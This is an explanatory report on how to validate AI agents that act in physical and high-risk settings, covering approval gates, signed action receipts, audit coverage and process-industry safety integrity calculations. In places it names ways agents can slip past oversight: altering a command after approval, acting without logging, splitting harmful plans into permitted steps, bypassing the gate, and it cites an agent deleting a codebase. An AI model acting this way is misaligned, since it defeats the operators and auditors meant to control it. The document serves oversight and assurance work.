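# Validating AI agents in high-consequence sectors beyond enforcement records

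## From a permitted command to a physical outcome

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, software interfaces or machines. A chatbot that only suggests turning down the heating would become part of an agent if it could control the boiler. Agents now make payments, change databases, run laboratory instruments and move robot arms.

The model is only one part of such a system. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research up to August 2026, Zhu and Cai (2026) define the whole system as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H is the harness (the software around the model, which supplies its tools, memory, permissions and retry rules), E is the environment in which it acts, and U is the person or institution that delegates authority to it. Changing any of the four produces a different system. They cite SWE-agent,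 a coding agent whose developers found that the commands and feedback available to a model can alter its performance even when the model stays the same. A safety result therefore applies to the configuration that was tested, and a hospital that installs the same model with different software cannot assume the result still holds.

Many designs add a gate, a component outside the agent that approves or refuses each proposed action. It may check a payment against a spending limit, or a drug order against a maximum dose. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places this check at the "execution boundary", the last point at which something can deny an action before it has an effect outside the software. Because the gate runs separately, a mistaken or manipulated model cannot rewrite the gate's rules. That protection holds only if every route to the device passes through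 the gate, a condition that Wu and colleagues leave to each installation.

A high-consequence deployment is a use in which a wrong action can kill, injure, or cause large or irreversible damage. Irreversibility matters almost as much as severity. A programmer can restore yesterday's copy of a file, but Zhu and Cai point out that physical processes have no general equivalent, since materials spill, wear and react. Recovery isn't guaranteed in software either. The Singapore Consensus, an international statement of AI safety research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), cites an agent that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025. Speed determines whether a person can step in. If an agent takes an irreversible step before asking for approval, the person can no longer prevent it.

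The same action can also expose more people if it is applied more widely. A bad solar inverter setting that is a nuisance on one roof becomes a grid problem when it is applied to every roof in a district. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026), a study of agents in electricity distribution, cites a 2025 disclosure of 46 vulnerabilities in the solar inverters and cloud platforms of three major vendors, which could allow someone to take over whole fleets of inverters.

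### Six links

For example, an agent that keeps an apartment building's rooftop water tank filled might propose the command "open the inlet valve for twenty minutes". The gate's only rule is that filling may not start when the tank is more than 90 per cent full. When everything works, six things happen in order.

1. The gate compares the level reading, 40 per cent, with the rule and permits the action.
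2. The harness sends the command to the valve controller.
3. The controller accepts it and returns an acknowledgement.
4. The controller carries it out: a motor turns the valve stem, and turns it back twenty minutes later.
5. The physical effect follows. The valve opens, water runs in and the level rises.
6. The outcome follows for people. The residents have water and the flat under the tank stays dry.

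Each of these can be true while the next is false.

A permitted command may never leave the building's computer. Wu and colleagues explain that a decision can become outdated between approval and use because evidence expires, someone replaces the policy, or the agent modifies the command after the gate has approved it. In their scheme, an approval therefore doesn't authorize execution by itself. It can support a separate single-use grant, which may expire or be revoked before anything happens. The tank then runs dry even though the log contains a valid approval. A modified command is worse because it may be sent with a run time of forty minutes when the gate approved twenty.

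A controller might not act on a command it is sent, for example because a plumber switched it to manual and forgot to switch it back. In *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026), a draft specification for records of agent actions, the verdict EXECUTED shows that the software dispatched or attempted the action at its own boundary, but not whether any controller accepted it.

The fact that a system accepted a command is weak evidence that it carried the command out. *RECEIPT* (2026), a study of agents that operate web infrastructure through typed commands, describes commands that skip the requested action but still return status 0, the conventional code for success. Checking for the requested effect catches this failure, which a monitor that relies on the status code can record as a success.

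An agent can also make the opposite error and treat a successful action as a failure. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), who present *ADF-EA*, a system for agents that control physical devices, note that a command may time out even though the action has succeeded. An agent that treats silence as failure would then repeat the action. In their example, an agent must put an object into a cabinet and close it. If the "put" command returns success but no observation confirms the placement, the system does not mark the step complete. The agent may look again, but it may repeat the command only if evidence shows that the first attempt failed and the device's rules allow another. If the cabinet was open and has since swung shut, the agent may reopen it, because that restores a lost condition. In simulated trials, the system completed all 14 test conditions meant to end in completion and sent no forbidden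 commands. The logic seems sound, but its decisions can be only as reliable as the observations it receives.

A device can also work correctly without changing anything. The motor may turn when the coupling between motor and valve has sheared, or the valve may open when the water company has shut off the main. In both cases, the controller reports success based on accurate readings. Toraman therefore does not count motor or controller telemetry alone as an observation of the object. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026), an evaluation of language models that direct robots, makes the same distinction. Its software stores the actions the model proposed, the commands it issued and the results it observed as three separate records.

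The last break is the hardest to detect from inside the software. Suppose the level sensor has stuck at 40 per cent when the tank is really at 95. The gate applies its rule correctly and the valve opens, but the tank overflows and water comes through the neighbour's ceiling. Five links have held, and the agent and the gate reached the same result because both relied on the same broken sensor. Xia calls this a shared-evidence failure, in which a gate approves an unsafe action because it uses the same wrong data as the agent. In Xia's account, gates of this sort test whether an action is safe if their data is right. They don't test whether the data is right, and a second check using the same data doesn't either.

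### Records, effects and outcomes

An evidence protocol specifies, for any sector, who must record an agent's actions, what they must record, and how others check the record. Its usual unit is the receipt, a signed record of one action or of one decision to allow or deny it. An operator can use receipts to support an enforcement assertion, which is a software system's statement that it applied a stated rule to a stated action. An example is "No filling began above 90 per cent".

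EBL-Core, a scheme by Wu and colleagues, shows how exacting these protocols can be. Its decision function takes two layers of policy, a trusted record of what the user wanted, the final command with all its parameters, the evidence, the context and the time. It returns a decision, a reason code and a derivation that a separate program can check. The gate may approve an action only if every piece of required evidence has the status VALID; UNKNOWN, MISSING, EXPIRED and CONFLICT all block it. In tests of their reference software, which covers one kind of financial transfer, 32 simultaneous attempts to use a single grant produced exactly one success in each of 100 trials, as specified.

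The stuck sensor could still lead to a VALID status, because its reading is present and in date and no other reading contradicts it. Wu and colleagues state that EBL-Core does not establish that evidence is true, that a device executed the command faithfully, or that the external outcome was correct.

An effect is the change an action makes in a device or process, such as a valve opening. An outcome is the result that matters to people or property, such as a tank that does not overflow. Software specifications, however, use "outcome" for something much earlier in the chain. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents as they run, requires every receipt to include an outcome field, which holds the execution result and any error details. In the tank example, this reaches the fourth link of the chain at best. Toraman goes further and separates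 three claims that can each fail alone: that an accountable person authorized the exact action beforehand, that a controller reported a result, and that an identified witness observed the intended effect against a criterion fixed in advance. The third claim extends as far as the water in the tank, but none of the three covers the neighbour's ceiling.

Confirming the physical outcome requires an independent measurement that neither the agent nor its gate produces, supplies or can alter. A float switch in the overflow pipe, wired to a lamp in the caretaker's office, would provide one. The agent's own log would not suffice. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) notes that the agent writes the log and that, by default, nothing else records each action.

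*Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computers and robots, says that checking an action requires both evidence of what happened and an independently specified account of what should have happened. It adds that physical evidence may be partial or late, or may come from the same source the acting system used. The caretaker's lamp provides only partial evidence. It shows an overflow but not a dry tank, so it can support only half of the outcome the residents care about.

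### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which is checking whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which is checking whether it is fit for its use. Validation includes checking whether the specification was the right one. Bengio and colleagues define it as ensuring that the specification meets the needs of the user, the developer or society.

The tank can pass the first check and fail the second even when every part works. Suppose a twenty-minute fill raises the level by 15 percentage points. A fill that starts at 89 per cent complies with the rule but would end at 104 per cent. The sensor is accurate, the receipts are genuine, and the assertion "no filling began above 90 per cent" is true. The rule is wrong for this tank because it limits the level at the start of a fill, while whether the tank exceeds its ceiling depends on the level at the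 end.

A similar problem appears in research on power networks, where a gate called TwinGridShield tests each action proposed by a language model on a computer model of the network before releasing it. Its developers reported zero unsafe releases and, as Xia relates, described that figure as conformance to the gate's own rule. When the recorded ratings of the network's branches were 20 per cent too high, the rate at which the gate accepted unsafe actions rose to 30 per cent. The zero was a verification result, and a grid operator who took it for validation would have been badly misled.

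Domain-specific validation means showing that an agent is fit for a stated use in a sector, judged by that sector's own hazards, measurements and acceptance limits. The claim holds only under the stated conditions of use, called the operating domain. For the tank, these would include the mains pressure, because the 15-point figure depends on it. If the pressure rises at night when nobody is drawing water, following a rule that was safe at noon may flood the building.

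### Competing protocols and open questions

No evidence protocol is the accepted standard. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) is one draft for recording or auditing agent actions, and it lists seven others, including Toraman's and *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026). These are individual submissions to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet. Such drafts lapse after six months, and neither Toraman's nor Farley's has yet entered a publication stream. *Notarized Agents* (2026) lists further projects, including a commercial product, that differ on matters as basic as who signs the record.

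Regulators have not settled on one format for AI logs. According to Sahu, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and the standard ISO 24970 gives an information model for AI logs, but neither prescribes an interoperable format that protects the records against alteration. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened an AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026 to support the development of interoperable, secure agents, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

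Agreement on a format would help auditors but leave two questions open. The first is which hazards, measurements and limits a sector must add to a general evidence protocol before it relies on an agent. A hospital and a grid operator will answer this very differently. The second is how to check the physical result against the software's record of what it enforced. The answer probably varies less across sectors, because the check always requires comparing that record with a measurement that the recording system did not make.

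The Singapore Consensus contains the nearest thing to an international position on the first question. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries worked on the document, which followed a meeting in May 2026. A companion report on agents sets out ten principles for managing their risks. The third is auditability, the ability to reconstruct what an agent did. The fourth, validated deployment, is separate, so a complete audit trail does not satisfy it. It calls for evaluation and release criteria that match the agent's level of autonomy, the sensitivity of its operating domain (roughly, its field of use) and the scope of its capabilities. These criteria should govern updates and withdrawal as well as first release.

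Bengio and colleagues divide the work among several parties. Developers build the test environments, deployers decide how much autonomy to grant and when to expand or restrict it, and outside evaluators test the agent in realistic, changing conditions. One of their examples is guidance from Amazon's cloud business, in which agents start under mandatory human oversight and the system automatically reduces their autonomy when it detects a security event. They call their findings exploratory and note that the testing and deployment stage has fewer established technical practices than other stages of an agent's life. The principle sets no numerical threshold for any sector. The people responsible for the tank would have to write down how many fills without an overflow are enough, at what mains pressure, and whose measurements count.

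## What logs, receipts and signatures can establish

An operator's first evidence about an agent usually comes from the operator's own software, because the gate can record each decision as it happens. But an ordinary log file is poor evidence, since whoever runs the server can edit it and a later auditor can't tell. Receipts use cryptography to address this problem.

### Making and checking a receipt

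Farley's draft shows the usual construction. Suppose the gate on the rooftop tank has just allowed the command "open the inlet valve for twenty minutes".

1. The gate computes a hash of the command and its arguments. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, and changing "twenty" to "forty" produces a different one. The arguments themselves stay out of the receipt, for privacy.
2. It hashes each policy file, lists the results by file name and hashes the list. Anyone with the published files can repeat the calculation and see which version of the 90 per cent rule the gate named.
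3. It adds the decision (allow, deny, limit the rate, or hold for human approval), the time and its own identifier.
4. It adds a hash of the previous receipt, which links the receipts into a chain.
5. It puts the fields into a standard order and spacing, so that every computer derives the same bytes, and signs those bytes with a private key.
6. An outside service may then timestamp the signed receipt.

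To check the receipt, an auditor obtains the gate's public key, rebuilds the signed bytes and tests the signature. The auditor can then recompute the policy hash, compare the stored command with its hash, and follow the links back through the chain. The public key has to come from somewhere other than the receipt, because a forger could enclose their own key. Farley calls a signature checked with a key from the receipt itself "strictly worse than no signature at all".

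Much of this is optional in Farley's format, including the hash of the arguments. A separate optional field lets auditors match receipts from different gates, but its inputs are the agent's identity, the type of action, the permission it needs and the time. A receipt with only that field would show that the gate allowed the agent to open the valve but not for how long, which is what matters to the people in the flat below.

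*Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Gomes Marques, 2026) requires the argument hash, the policy hash, the chain and the timestamp. The operator must also keep the underlying data for as long as the law requires it to keep the receipt, since a hash of a lost command is useless. If the gate evaluated no policy, it may not write "allow" and must record the action only as an observation. The draft also bans floating-point numbers from hashed data, because common programming libraries write the same decimal number in different ways, which changes the hash. A hospital or laboratory must therefore enter a dose of 2.5 milligrams as text or as a fraction.

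A timestamping authority can sign the receipt's hash together with the current time, or the OpenTimestamps service can commit the hash to the Bitcoin blockchain, for which the draft allows seven days. Either method makes it hard to invent a receipt in June and date it March. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, points out that such an anchor shows only that the record existed by a certain time, not when the event happened. The protection also depends on who runs the timestamping authority. Gomes Marques lets an operator run its own, which seems to remove much of that protection.

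Farley's and Gomes Marques's documents are both individual drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force. Farley's third revision dates from August 2026 and expires on 2 March 2027, while Gomes Marques's seventh dates from July 2026 and expires on 21 January 2027. Both seek "Informational" status, which would not make either an internet standard. Gomes Marques presents the profile as an overlay on Farley's format but computes each chain link from the signed content alone, whereas Farley now computes it from the whole receipt, including the signature. Software built for one would therefore report the other's intact chains as broken.

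Removing a receipt from the middle of a chain breaks the next link, but if someone removes the last ten, the remaining receipts still verify. Farley notes that the receipt an operator would most like to hide is usually the most recent. The remedy is to deposit the number of receipts and the latest hash at regular intervals somewhere the operator cannot rewrite them. An operator could still keep two consistent histories and show each to a different auditor. Farley leaves that problem to other mechanisms, such as a log that several witnesses compare.

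### EBL-Core: from intent to single-use grant

A receipt describes a decision the gate has already made. EBL-Core, a scheme by Wu and colleagues, sets out what must be true before the gate decides and carries the result through to the moment of execution. Their worked example is a company payment.

Someone with authority asks for a transfer of at most 10,000 USDC, a digital dollar, to an approved recipient called Alice. The system turns the request into an *intent*, a structured record of its limits. The agent then proposes a fully specified *candidate action*, a transfer of 7,500 USDC to Alice on a named network with a fee of no more than 25. Two policies apply. The root policy caps transfers at 10,000 and requires evidence that Alice is on the approved list and that the account holds enough money. The operational policy, which staff can change more freely, lowers the cap to 9,000 and requires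 evidence that enough people approved the payment. Wu and colleagues call these requirements *evidence obligations*.

The operational policy can tighten the root policy but never loosen it. If K is the root policy and P the operational one, then

Allow(K, P) ⊆ Allow(K, ∅),

where Allow is the set of actions the gate would permit and ∅ means no operational policy at all. The reason is simple. An action must satisfy both policies, and P has no power to delete or reinterpret anything in K. In a hospital, this would let a ward lower a maximum dose without being able to raise it. The guarantee holds for a fixed K, and whoever administers the root policy can still replace it with a worse one.

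When all the conditions hold, the system writes a *release contract* that ties the decision to the time, the exact policy versions, and hashes of the intent, action, evidence and context. It derives a single-use *grant* from this contract and checks the conditions again when someone tries to use the grant. The grant fails if the approval has expired, if either policy has a new version, or if a hash no longer matches, for example because the recipient has changed from Alice to Bob. Once used, expired or revoked, a grant can't be reactivated.

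The tests went well within their scope. All 34 static vectors (fixed inputs, some deliberately malformed, with known correct answers) gave the expected decision and reason, as did 15 checks on tampering and the life cycle of a grant. Simultaneous attempts to use one grant never produced a second payment, and in 100 trials that tried to use and revoke a grant at the same time, no payment followed a revocation. During development, the tests also revealed that the program that decides and the program that checks classified an empty target field differently.

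These results show that the specified rules can be implemented and behave as written, but they are limited evidence about a deployed system. The payments were entries in a computer's memory, and the same team wrote both programs using shared hashing code, so an error in that code could go unnoticed.

EBL-Core is also difficult to apply to physical devices because it requires the final check, the use of the grant and the effect to happen as one indivisible step, so that conditions can't change in between. A payment system can do this because the grant and the payment are both database entries, but a valve takes seconds to turn, and a database rollback can't undo the flow of water. Wu and colleagues leave physical devices to future work, but they sketch a profile that would cover the exact command, device and duration; the device's state and safety limits; and tests with stale sensor data.

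The EBL-Core paper acknowledges limits to the scheme. It starts only after software has turned a person's request into an intent. If that software picks the wrong Alice, every later check will protect a payment to the wrong person. The scheme also can't show that the root policy is right or that nobody has stolen a signing key, and it couldn't detect the tank's stuck sensor or sheared coupling. Nor can it guarantee *complete mediation*, the condition that every route to the effect passes through the gate. If someone used a maintenance login to open the valve directly, EBL-Core's records would still be in order.

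### Preconditions attested by outside institutions

EBL-Core can require evidence of any kind, but an operator might meet the requirement with its own data. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes taking the evidence from separate institutions, modelled on how societies already govern doctors and judges. A doctor can prescribe a controlled drug without anyone monitoring their reasoning, but the prescription needs a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence, each from a different authority.

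In Salfeld-Nebgen's scheme, the agent declares a proposed action and receives a random identifier for that request. It then collects signed statements from the institutions, each containing the identifier and an expiry time, so that it can't reuse an old clearance for a new request. A central hub checks the signatures and applies a fixed rule. In the prescribing example, the hub requires a cleared interaction check, a valid licence from the US Drug Enforcement Administration and a patient aged at least 18. If the patient was transferred from elsewhere, the hub also requires a receipt from an earlier governed action, showing that the medical records were released.

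This adds what the receipts lacked, conditions that come from medicine and that the agent can't forge. Farley's format has room for similar statements. It sensibly has auditors count a statement as independent only after learning from outside the receipt that someone other than the gate controls the signing key, because a gate could sign "independent" evidence with its own key.

The signature still proves only that the institution made the statement. An interaction service can check only the drugs on the patient's record, so a patient who buys St John's wort at a supermarket may pass. Facts can also change between the check and the prescription. The expiry time limits how long that gap can last but doesn't eliminate it, and Salfeld-Nebgen suggests a second check just before execution for facts that can change abruptly. The hub also can't verify that its rule is the right one, or detect whether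 an agent has split a harmful plan into steps that are each legitimate. Every condition in the example concerns the time before the prescription, so the record doesn't show whether the patient takes the drug or gets better on it.

### Claims about many actions

The evidence discussed so far concerns individual actions, but operators tend to make claims about all of an agent's actions. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* says that such a claim can be checked only if it includes the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim, who writes those records, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" includes none of these. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records.

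An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action in some period met a policy. The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish even one violation. It is *supported* if there is evidence that the records captured every relevant action and that each one complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

The chapter uses an invented case in which a firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. A narrower version of the claim can be checked: for every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026, a signed-in person had already approved a grant naming the recipient and the file. The relevant logs are the one the agent writes, the authorization server's record of grants, and the mail gateway's record of what was sent.

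- For one email, all three logs agree, and it complied.
- A second went out after someone clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window, but the server holds no grant for it. If the server's log is complete, this email contradicts the whole March claim.
- The server's log for the hour of a third email is lost. That email is undecidable, because the grant may have existed.
- The gateway shows four emails from the agent's account where the agent's signed and unbroken log has three. The agent may have sent the fourth, or a person may have used the same account, so this one is undecidable too.

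The last item illustrates the chapter's main result, which has a short proof. In one possible history, the agent sends emails a and b, both approved. In another, it also sends c without approval and doesn't log it. The agent's log is identical in both histories, so any rule that uses only that log must give the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so "undecidable" is the only verdict that is never wrong.

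Signatures don't help, because they cover the entries for a and b, which are the same in both histories. A hash chain or an outside timestamp on the log doesn't help either. All of these protect *integrity*, meaning that nobody has altered the existing records. The claim also needs evidence of *coverage*, meaning that every relevant action was recorded, and the agent's own log cannot provide that evidence.

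The proof assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them, and that independent writers record accurately. Both assumptions are optimistic, particularly in a plant with ageing sensors. The negative result holds without them, since less reliable records only add histories that an auditor can't tell apart. The positive result, that one exception is enough to contradict a claim, is less robust, because a faulty flow meter could record a filling that never took place and so contradict a true claim.

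Some experimental evidence supports this. The chapter cites *Hearsay* (2026), in which Dai, Yang and colleagues planted 28 omissions and fabrications in records of an agent's activity. A hash chain that the agent's own harness kept over its log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The sample is small, but the difference is stark. The chapter's own method has not been tested this way.

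An operator can put a figure on coverage, within limits. Brömme defines it as

C = M / N,

where N is the number of events that should have occurred under an independently written plan, and M is the number of those for which a validated record exists. Suppose the tank's timetable calls for two fillings a day, or 62 in March, and the log has valid records of 59. Then C is about 0.95 and somebody should look for the other three. If the operator took N from the log instead, N would be 59 and C would be a perfect 1, however many records had gone missing.

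Even a truthfully reported 1 would not prove that the log is complete. An unscheduled filling appears in neither M nor N, and it is the kind that floods a building. A meter on the inlet pipe, read by the water company, would be better evidence, because the water has to pass through it whether or not anyone planned the filling. The meter would show that water had flowed but not who had opened the valve, a limit the mail gateway also had with the fourth email.

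### Receipts signed by the receiver

Because a log written by the agent's side may be unreliable, *Notarized Agents* proposes that the service receiving an agent's request sign a receipt for it. In the paper's protocol, Sello, the agent presents an authorization token that contains its owner's public encryption key. The service carries out or refuses the request, then writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the time, and a status of success, error or denied. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it, and publishes it in a public log that outside witnesses countersign. The owner later searches that log for receipts linked to the token.

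A compromised agent can't forge these receipts because it never holds the service's key. On a laptop, creating a receipt takes about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one takes about 0.28, excluding the time to reach a public log. The protocol also accounts for stolen service keys. A thief can backdate a receipt, but the public log assigns its own time to each entry, and owners reject anything logged after the key's revocation.

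Coverage improves, but only for services that take part. If an agent acts through another route, it leaves no receipt, and its owner can't tell whether it acted. A service could also collude with the operator. The public log might hold twenty matching receipts and return only ten, all of which would pass every check. Owners can reduce the risk of missing receipts by downloading the whole log or using several independent logs. The larger obstacle is that services have little reason to adopt Sello, and as of May 2026 none had.

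A receipt from a bank comes close to being a record of the effect itself, because the payment happens in the bank's ledger. A valve controller's receipt could prove that the controller received the twenty-minute command and reported success, which is more than the gate's receipt can prove. But it could not prove what happened to the water, which is outside the controller, and some devices accept a command and do nothing. Sello's receipt has no field for a separate observation of the result, unless the service adds its own.

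The controller may not be independent either. Sello assumes that the agent's operator doesn't hold the receiver's signing key, which is reasonable when the receiver is a bank or an email provider. In a factory, a hospital or the building with the tank, the same organization will often run the agent and own the controller. It could then sign any receipt it liked, and the receipt would in effect be the operator's own record.

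Sensors can also sign their measurements. Farley describes a sensor for refrigerated transport that records temperature, movement, location and light, and issues receipts in the same format as the software. If the customer owns the sensor and the haulier's agent can't alter its readings, the receipts come much closer to being evidence of the goods' condition. They identify the device and protect its readings from later editing. Whether a reading of 4 °C matches the vaccine's temperature depends on where the probe was and how recently it was calibrated, since a probe next to the cooling vent would produce equally valid signatures.

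## What sector safety standards require

Sector standards define what counts as a failure, which general evidence protocols leave open. For example, a customer's own sensor can prove that a vaccine shipment reached 9 °C, but that reading is a failure only because a medical rule requires most refrigerated vaccines to stay between 2 and 8 °C. Sector standards also specify how long a shipment may stay outside that range, where the probe must be placed and who may release the batch.

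Lotto, Brighente and Conti (2026), in *Safety-Aware Zero Trust Enforcement for IoT and Cyber-Physical Systems*, list what a sector has to supply. "Zero trust" is a security approach that checks every request afresh instead of trusting whatever sits inside the company network. Lotto and colleagues extend it to equipment that controls physical processes, and propose that each sector declare:

- its enforcement units and modes, meaning the smallest parts an operator can restrict separately and the degrees of restriction each part supports (a valve might accept every command, only small changes, or none);
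- its evidence and timing model, meaning which measurements count, how old they may be and how quickly a decision must take effect;
- its hard admissibility conditions, the limits that no advantage elsewhere can outweigh;
- its consequence and counterfactual models, which predict the harm from a response and compare it with what would have happened otherwise;
- its fallback and recovery procedures;
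- its audit record.

A receipt covers the last item and part of the second, but the rest requires knowledge of the process. Lotto and colleagues present the list as a task for future work and have tried their framework on only one simulated power grid. The list also omits an acceptable failure rate and a qualified assessor independent of the people making the claim, both of which older safety standards require.

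### From a hazard to a safety function

The process industry, which includes refineries and chemical plants, has the most explicit method. Its main standard is IEC 61511, the sector version of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety systems that use electronics or software. The equipment maker ABB reproduces the IEC 61508 life cycle, in which hazard and risk analysis is the third of 16 phases and engineers start building the safety system in the ninth, so a vendor who offers a finished gate for an AI agent has skipped most of the eight phases that come before building.

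Suppose an agent controls the filling of a solvent tank. The plant's engineers first ask what could go wrong at each step. For example, the tank could overflow and the solvent vapour could ignite. They estimate that ordinary level control would let this happen about once in ten years, but the company's limit for such a spill is once in 1,000 years. Another safeguard must therefore stop at least 99 of every 100 overfills.

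A *safety function* is an automatic action that brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. For a tank, it might read, "When the level reaches 95 per cent, close the inlet valve within 30 seconds and keep it closed." This specifies the measurement and its limit, the safe state and the response time. The engineers have to show that the liquid takes more than 30 seconds to rise from 95 per cent to the rim at the highest possible flow.

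The rule for the rooftop tank's gate limited the level at the start of a fill. The gate's designers began with a command they wanted to restrict, whereas the chemical engineers begin with the spill, so they are more likely to choose a rule about the level that causes it.

The tolerable frequency is partly a social judgement, so calculation alone can't determine it. Some sectors make part of that judgement collectively. For example, the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Application of IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 in the Norwegian Petroleum Industry* (2020) recommends integrity requirements for that country's petroleum industry, which gives each operator a starting point.

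### Integrity levels and what they measure

The standards grade safety functions by *safety integrity level* (SIL). The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a training presentation from a cross-industry group, gives the ranges for functions that rarely act. The instrument maker PR electronics gives the hourly ranges for functions that act often or continuously.

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour |
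|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A *demand* is an occasion when the function has to act. IEC 61508 uses the probability of failure on demand for functions that act no more than once a year, such as the overfill trip. A gate that checks every command from an agent works all the time, so the hourly column applies to it. A gate that just meets SIL 2 is allowed about one dangerous failure in 114 years of operation, which is longer than anyone will test a single device.

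Most gates for AI agents come without a stated failure rate. *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), covers equipment like this. It applies to functions that reduce risk by a factor of ten or less and to functions whose integrity nobody has determined. Even these need a precise specification, competent staff, control over software changes and periodic tests for hidden dangerous faults. Plants must also keep control and safety functions independent of each other wherever that is reasonably practicable.

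### A worked example

In this example, the overfill trip is a single *channel* made up of a level sensor, a logic unit and a valve. Its assumed rate of dangerous undetected failures is λ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. A failure is "dangerous" if the trip would not act when needed, and "undetected" if nothing reveals it in normal running. Once a year, technicians carry out a *proof test* by raising the level, or simulating a high one, and checking that the valve closes.

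The interval between tests, T, is 8,760 hours. At time t after a successful test, the chance that a hidden fault has appeared is about λt. Averaged over the year, this gives

PFDavg ≈ λT / 2 = 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.009,

where PFDavg is the average probability of failure on demand. The trip falls in the SIL 2 range. With one overfill every ten years, the plant can expect a spill about once in 1,140 years, so it meets its limit narrowly.

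The company now adds a second channel with its own sensor, logic and valve, and either channel can stop the filling. If the two failed independently, the average would be (λT)² / 3, or about 0.0001, some 86 times better than one channel. But some events disable both. The sensors may come from one bad batch, the same technician may calibrate both wrongly, or solvent residue may jam both valves. Engineers call these *common-cause failures* and write β for their share of the failure rate. With β at 10 per cent,

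PFDavg ≈ ((1 − β)λT)² / 3 + βλT / 2 ≈ 0.00008 + 0.00088 = 0.00096.

Shared causes account for about 91 per cent of the total. The second channel makes the trip about nine times less likely to fail, rather than 86 times. Eliminating every separate failure would only reduce the total to 0.00088, while halving β to 5 per cent would reduce it to about 0.0005. Spending money on a different make of sensor, fitted by a different crew, therefore improves safety more here than spending it on better copies of the same sensor. The 61508 Association's full formulas also include detected failures and repair times, but these barely change the result in this case.

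The shared-evidence failure that Xia describes is a common-cause failure. If a gate reads the same level sensor as the agent, β is 100 per cent for faults in that sensor. β is harder to estimate for a second AI model that reviews the agent's commands, because the estimation method in IEC 61508 covers hardware and gives no figure for two language models trained on much the same text.

The calculation also assumed a perfect proof test. The 61508 Association compares a typical valve test with the ways such valves fail, and finds that timing the closure and inspecting the valve would reveal 85 per cent of dangerous failures. The other 15 per cent are internal leaks, which need a separate leak test because a leaking valve still closes on time and signals that it is closed while letting solvent through.

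Suppose the single-channel trip gets this 85 per cent test every year, and the plant restores the equipment to as-new condition only every ten years. Its average becomes

0.85 × 0.00876 + 0.15 × 0.0876 ≈ 0.021.

The trip drops to SIL 1 and a spill is expected about once in 490 years, well short of the company's limit. The components haven't changed, but the engineers now count the failures their test can't detect.

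The Association's example is a pressure protection system with three transmitters, duplicated electronics and two shut-off valves. Its failure probability is 0.0013 if tests are perfect and 0.0034 under more realistic assumptions. The valves contribute about four-fifths of both figures, while the electronics that make the decision contribute less than 0.2 per cent. Replacing those electronics with a perfect gate would therefore barely improve the system.

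These figures cover only random hardware failures. A programming error or a wrong limit is a *systematic* failure, which recurs whenever the same conditions do, and a failure rate describes it poorly. The standards address systematic failures by prescribing development methods, reviews and independent assessment. IEC 61508 allows an independent person to do the assessment at the lower levels but requires an independent organisation at the highest.

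### Aviation, nuclear power and machinery

Medical devices and road vehicles have their own rules, which address the same questions but rely more on clinical and field evidence.

| | Aviation | Nuclear power | Machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of assessment | A function in a particular aircraft, graded by the worst effect of its failure | A plant's safety functions, graded by their importance in preventing and limiting accidents | A machine or safety component, for its intended use and foreseeable misuse |
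| Assessor | The aviation authority, on evidence from the designer | The national nuclear regulator, on evidence from the operator | The manufacturer, or an outside body for listed categories |
| Main evidence | Requirements traced to design and tests; failure analysis | Accident analysis, equipment tests, diverse backup protection | Risk assessment, reliability of safety functions, measured stopping times |
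| Learning components | Project by project if fixed before use; still a research topic if they learn in service | General principles, no dedicated standard | Outside assessment if a self-evolving component performs a safety function |

Aviation grades software by five *design assurance levels*, based on how severe the effects of a failure would be, from catastrophic to no safety effect. Engineers then trace each requirement for the aircraft down to the code that fulfils it. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains that this doesn't work for a neural network, because nobody can derive its thousands of weights from the requirements or trace them back.

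The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. A developer can assure a learned system before use but must assure each new version again. A language-model agent is hard to classify this way because its weights may be fixed while its stored memory, tools and instructions change every day. Zhu and Cai would count the agent as a different system after each such change. The FAA plans to gain experience with low-risk functions first and to agree on the evidence separately for each project.

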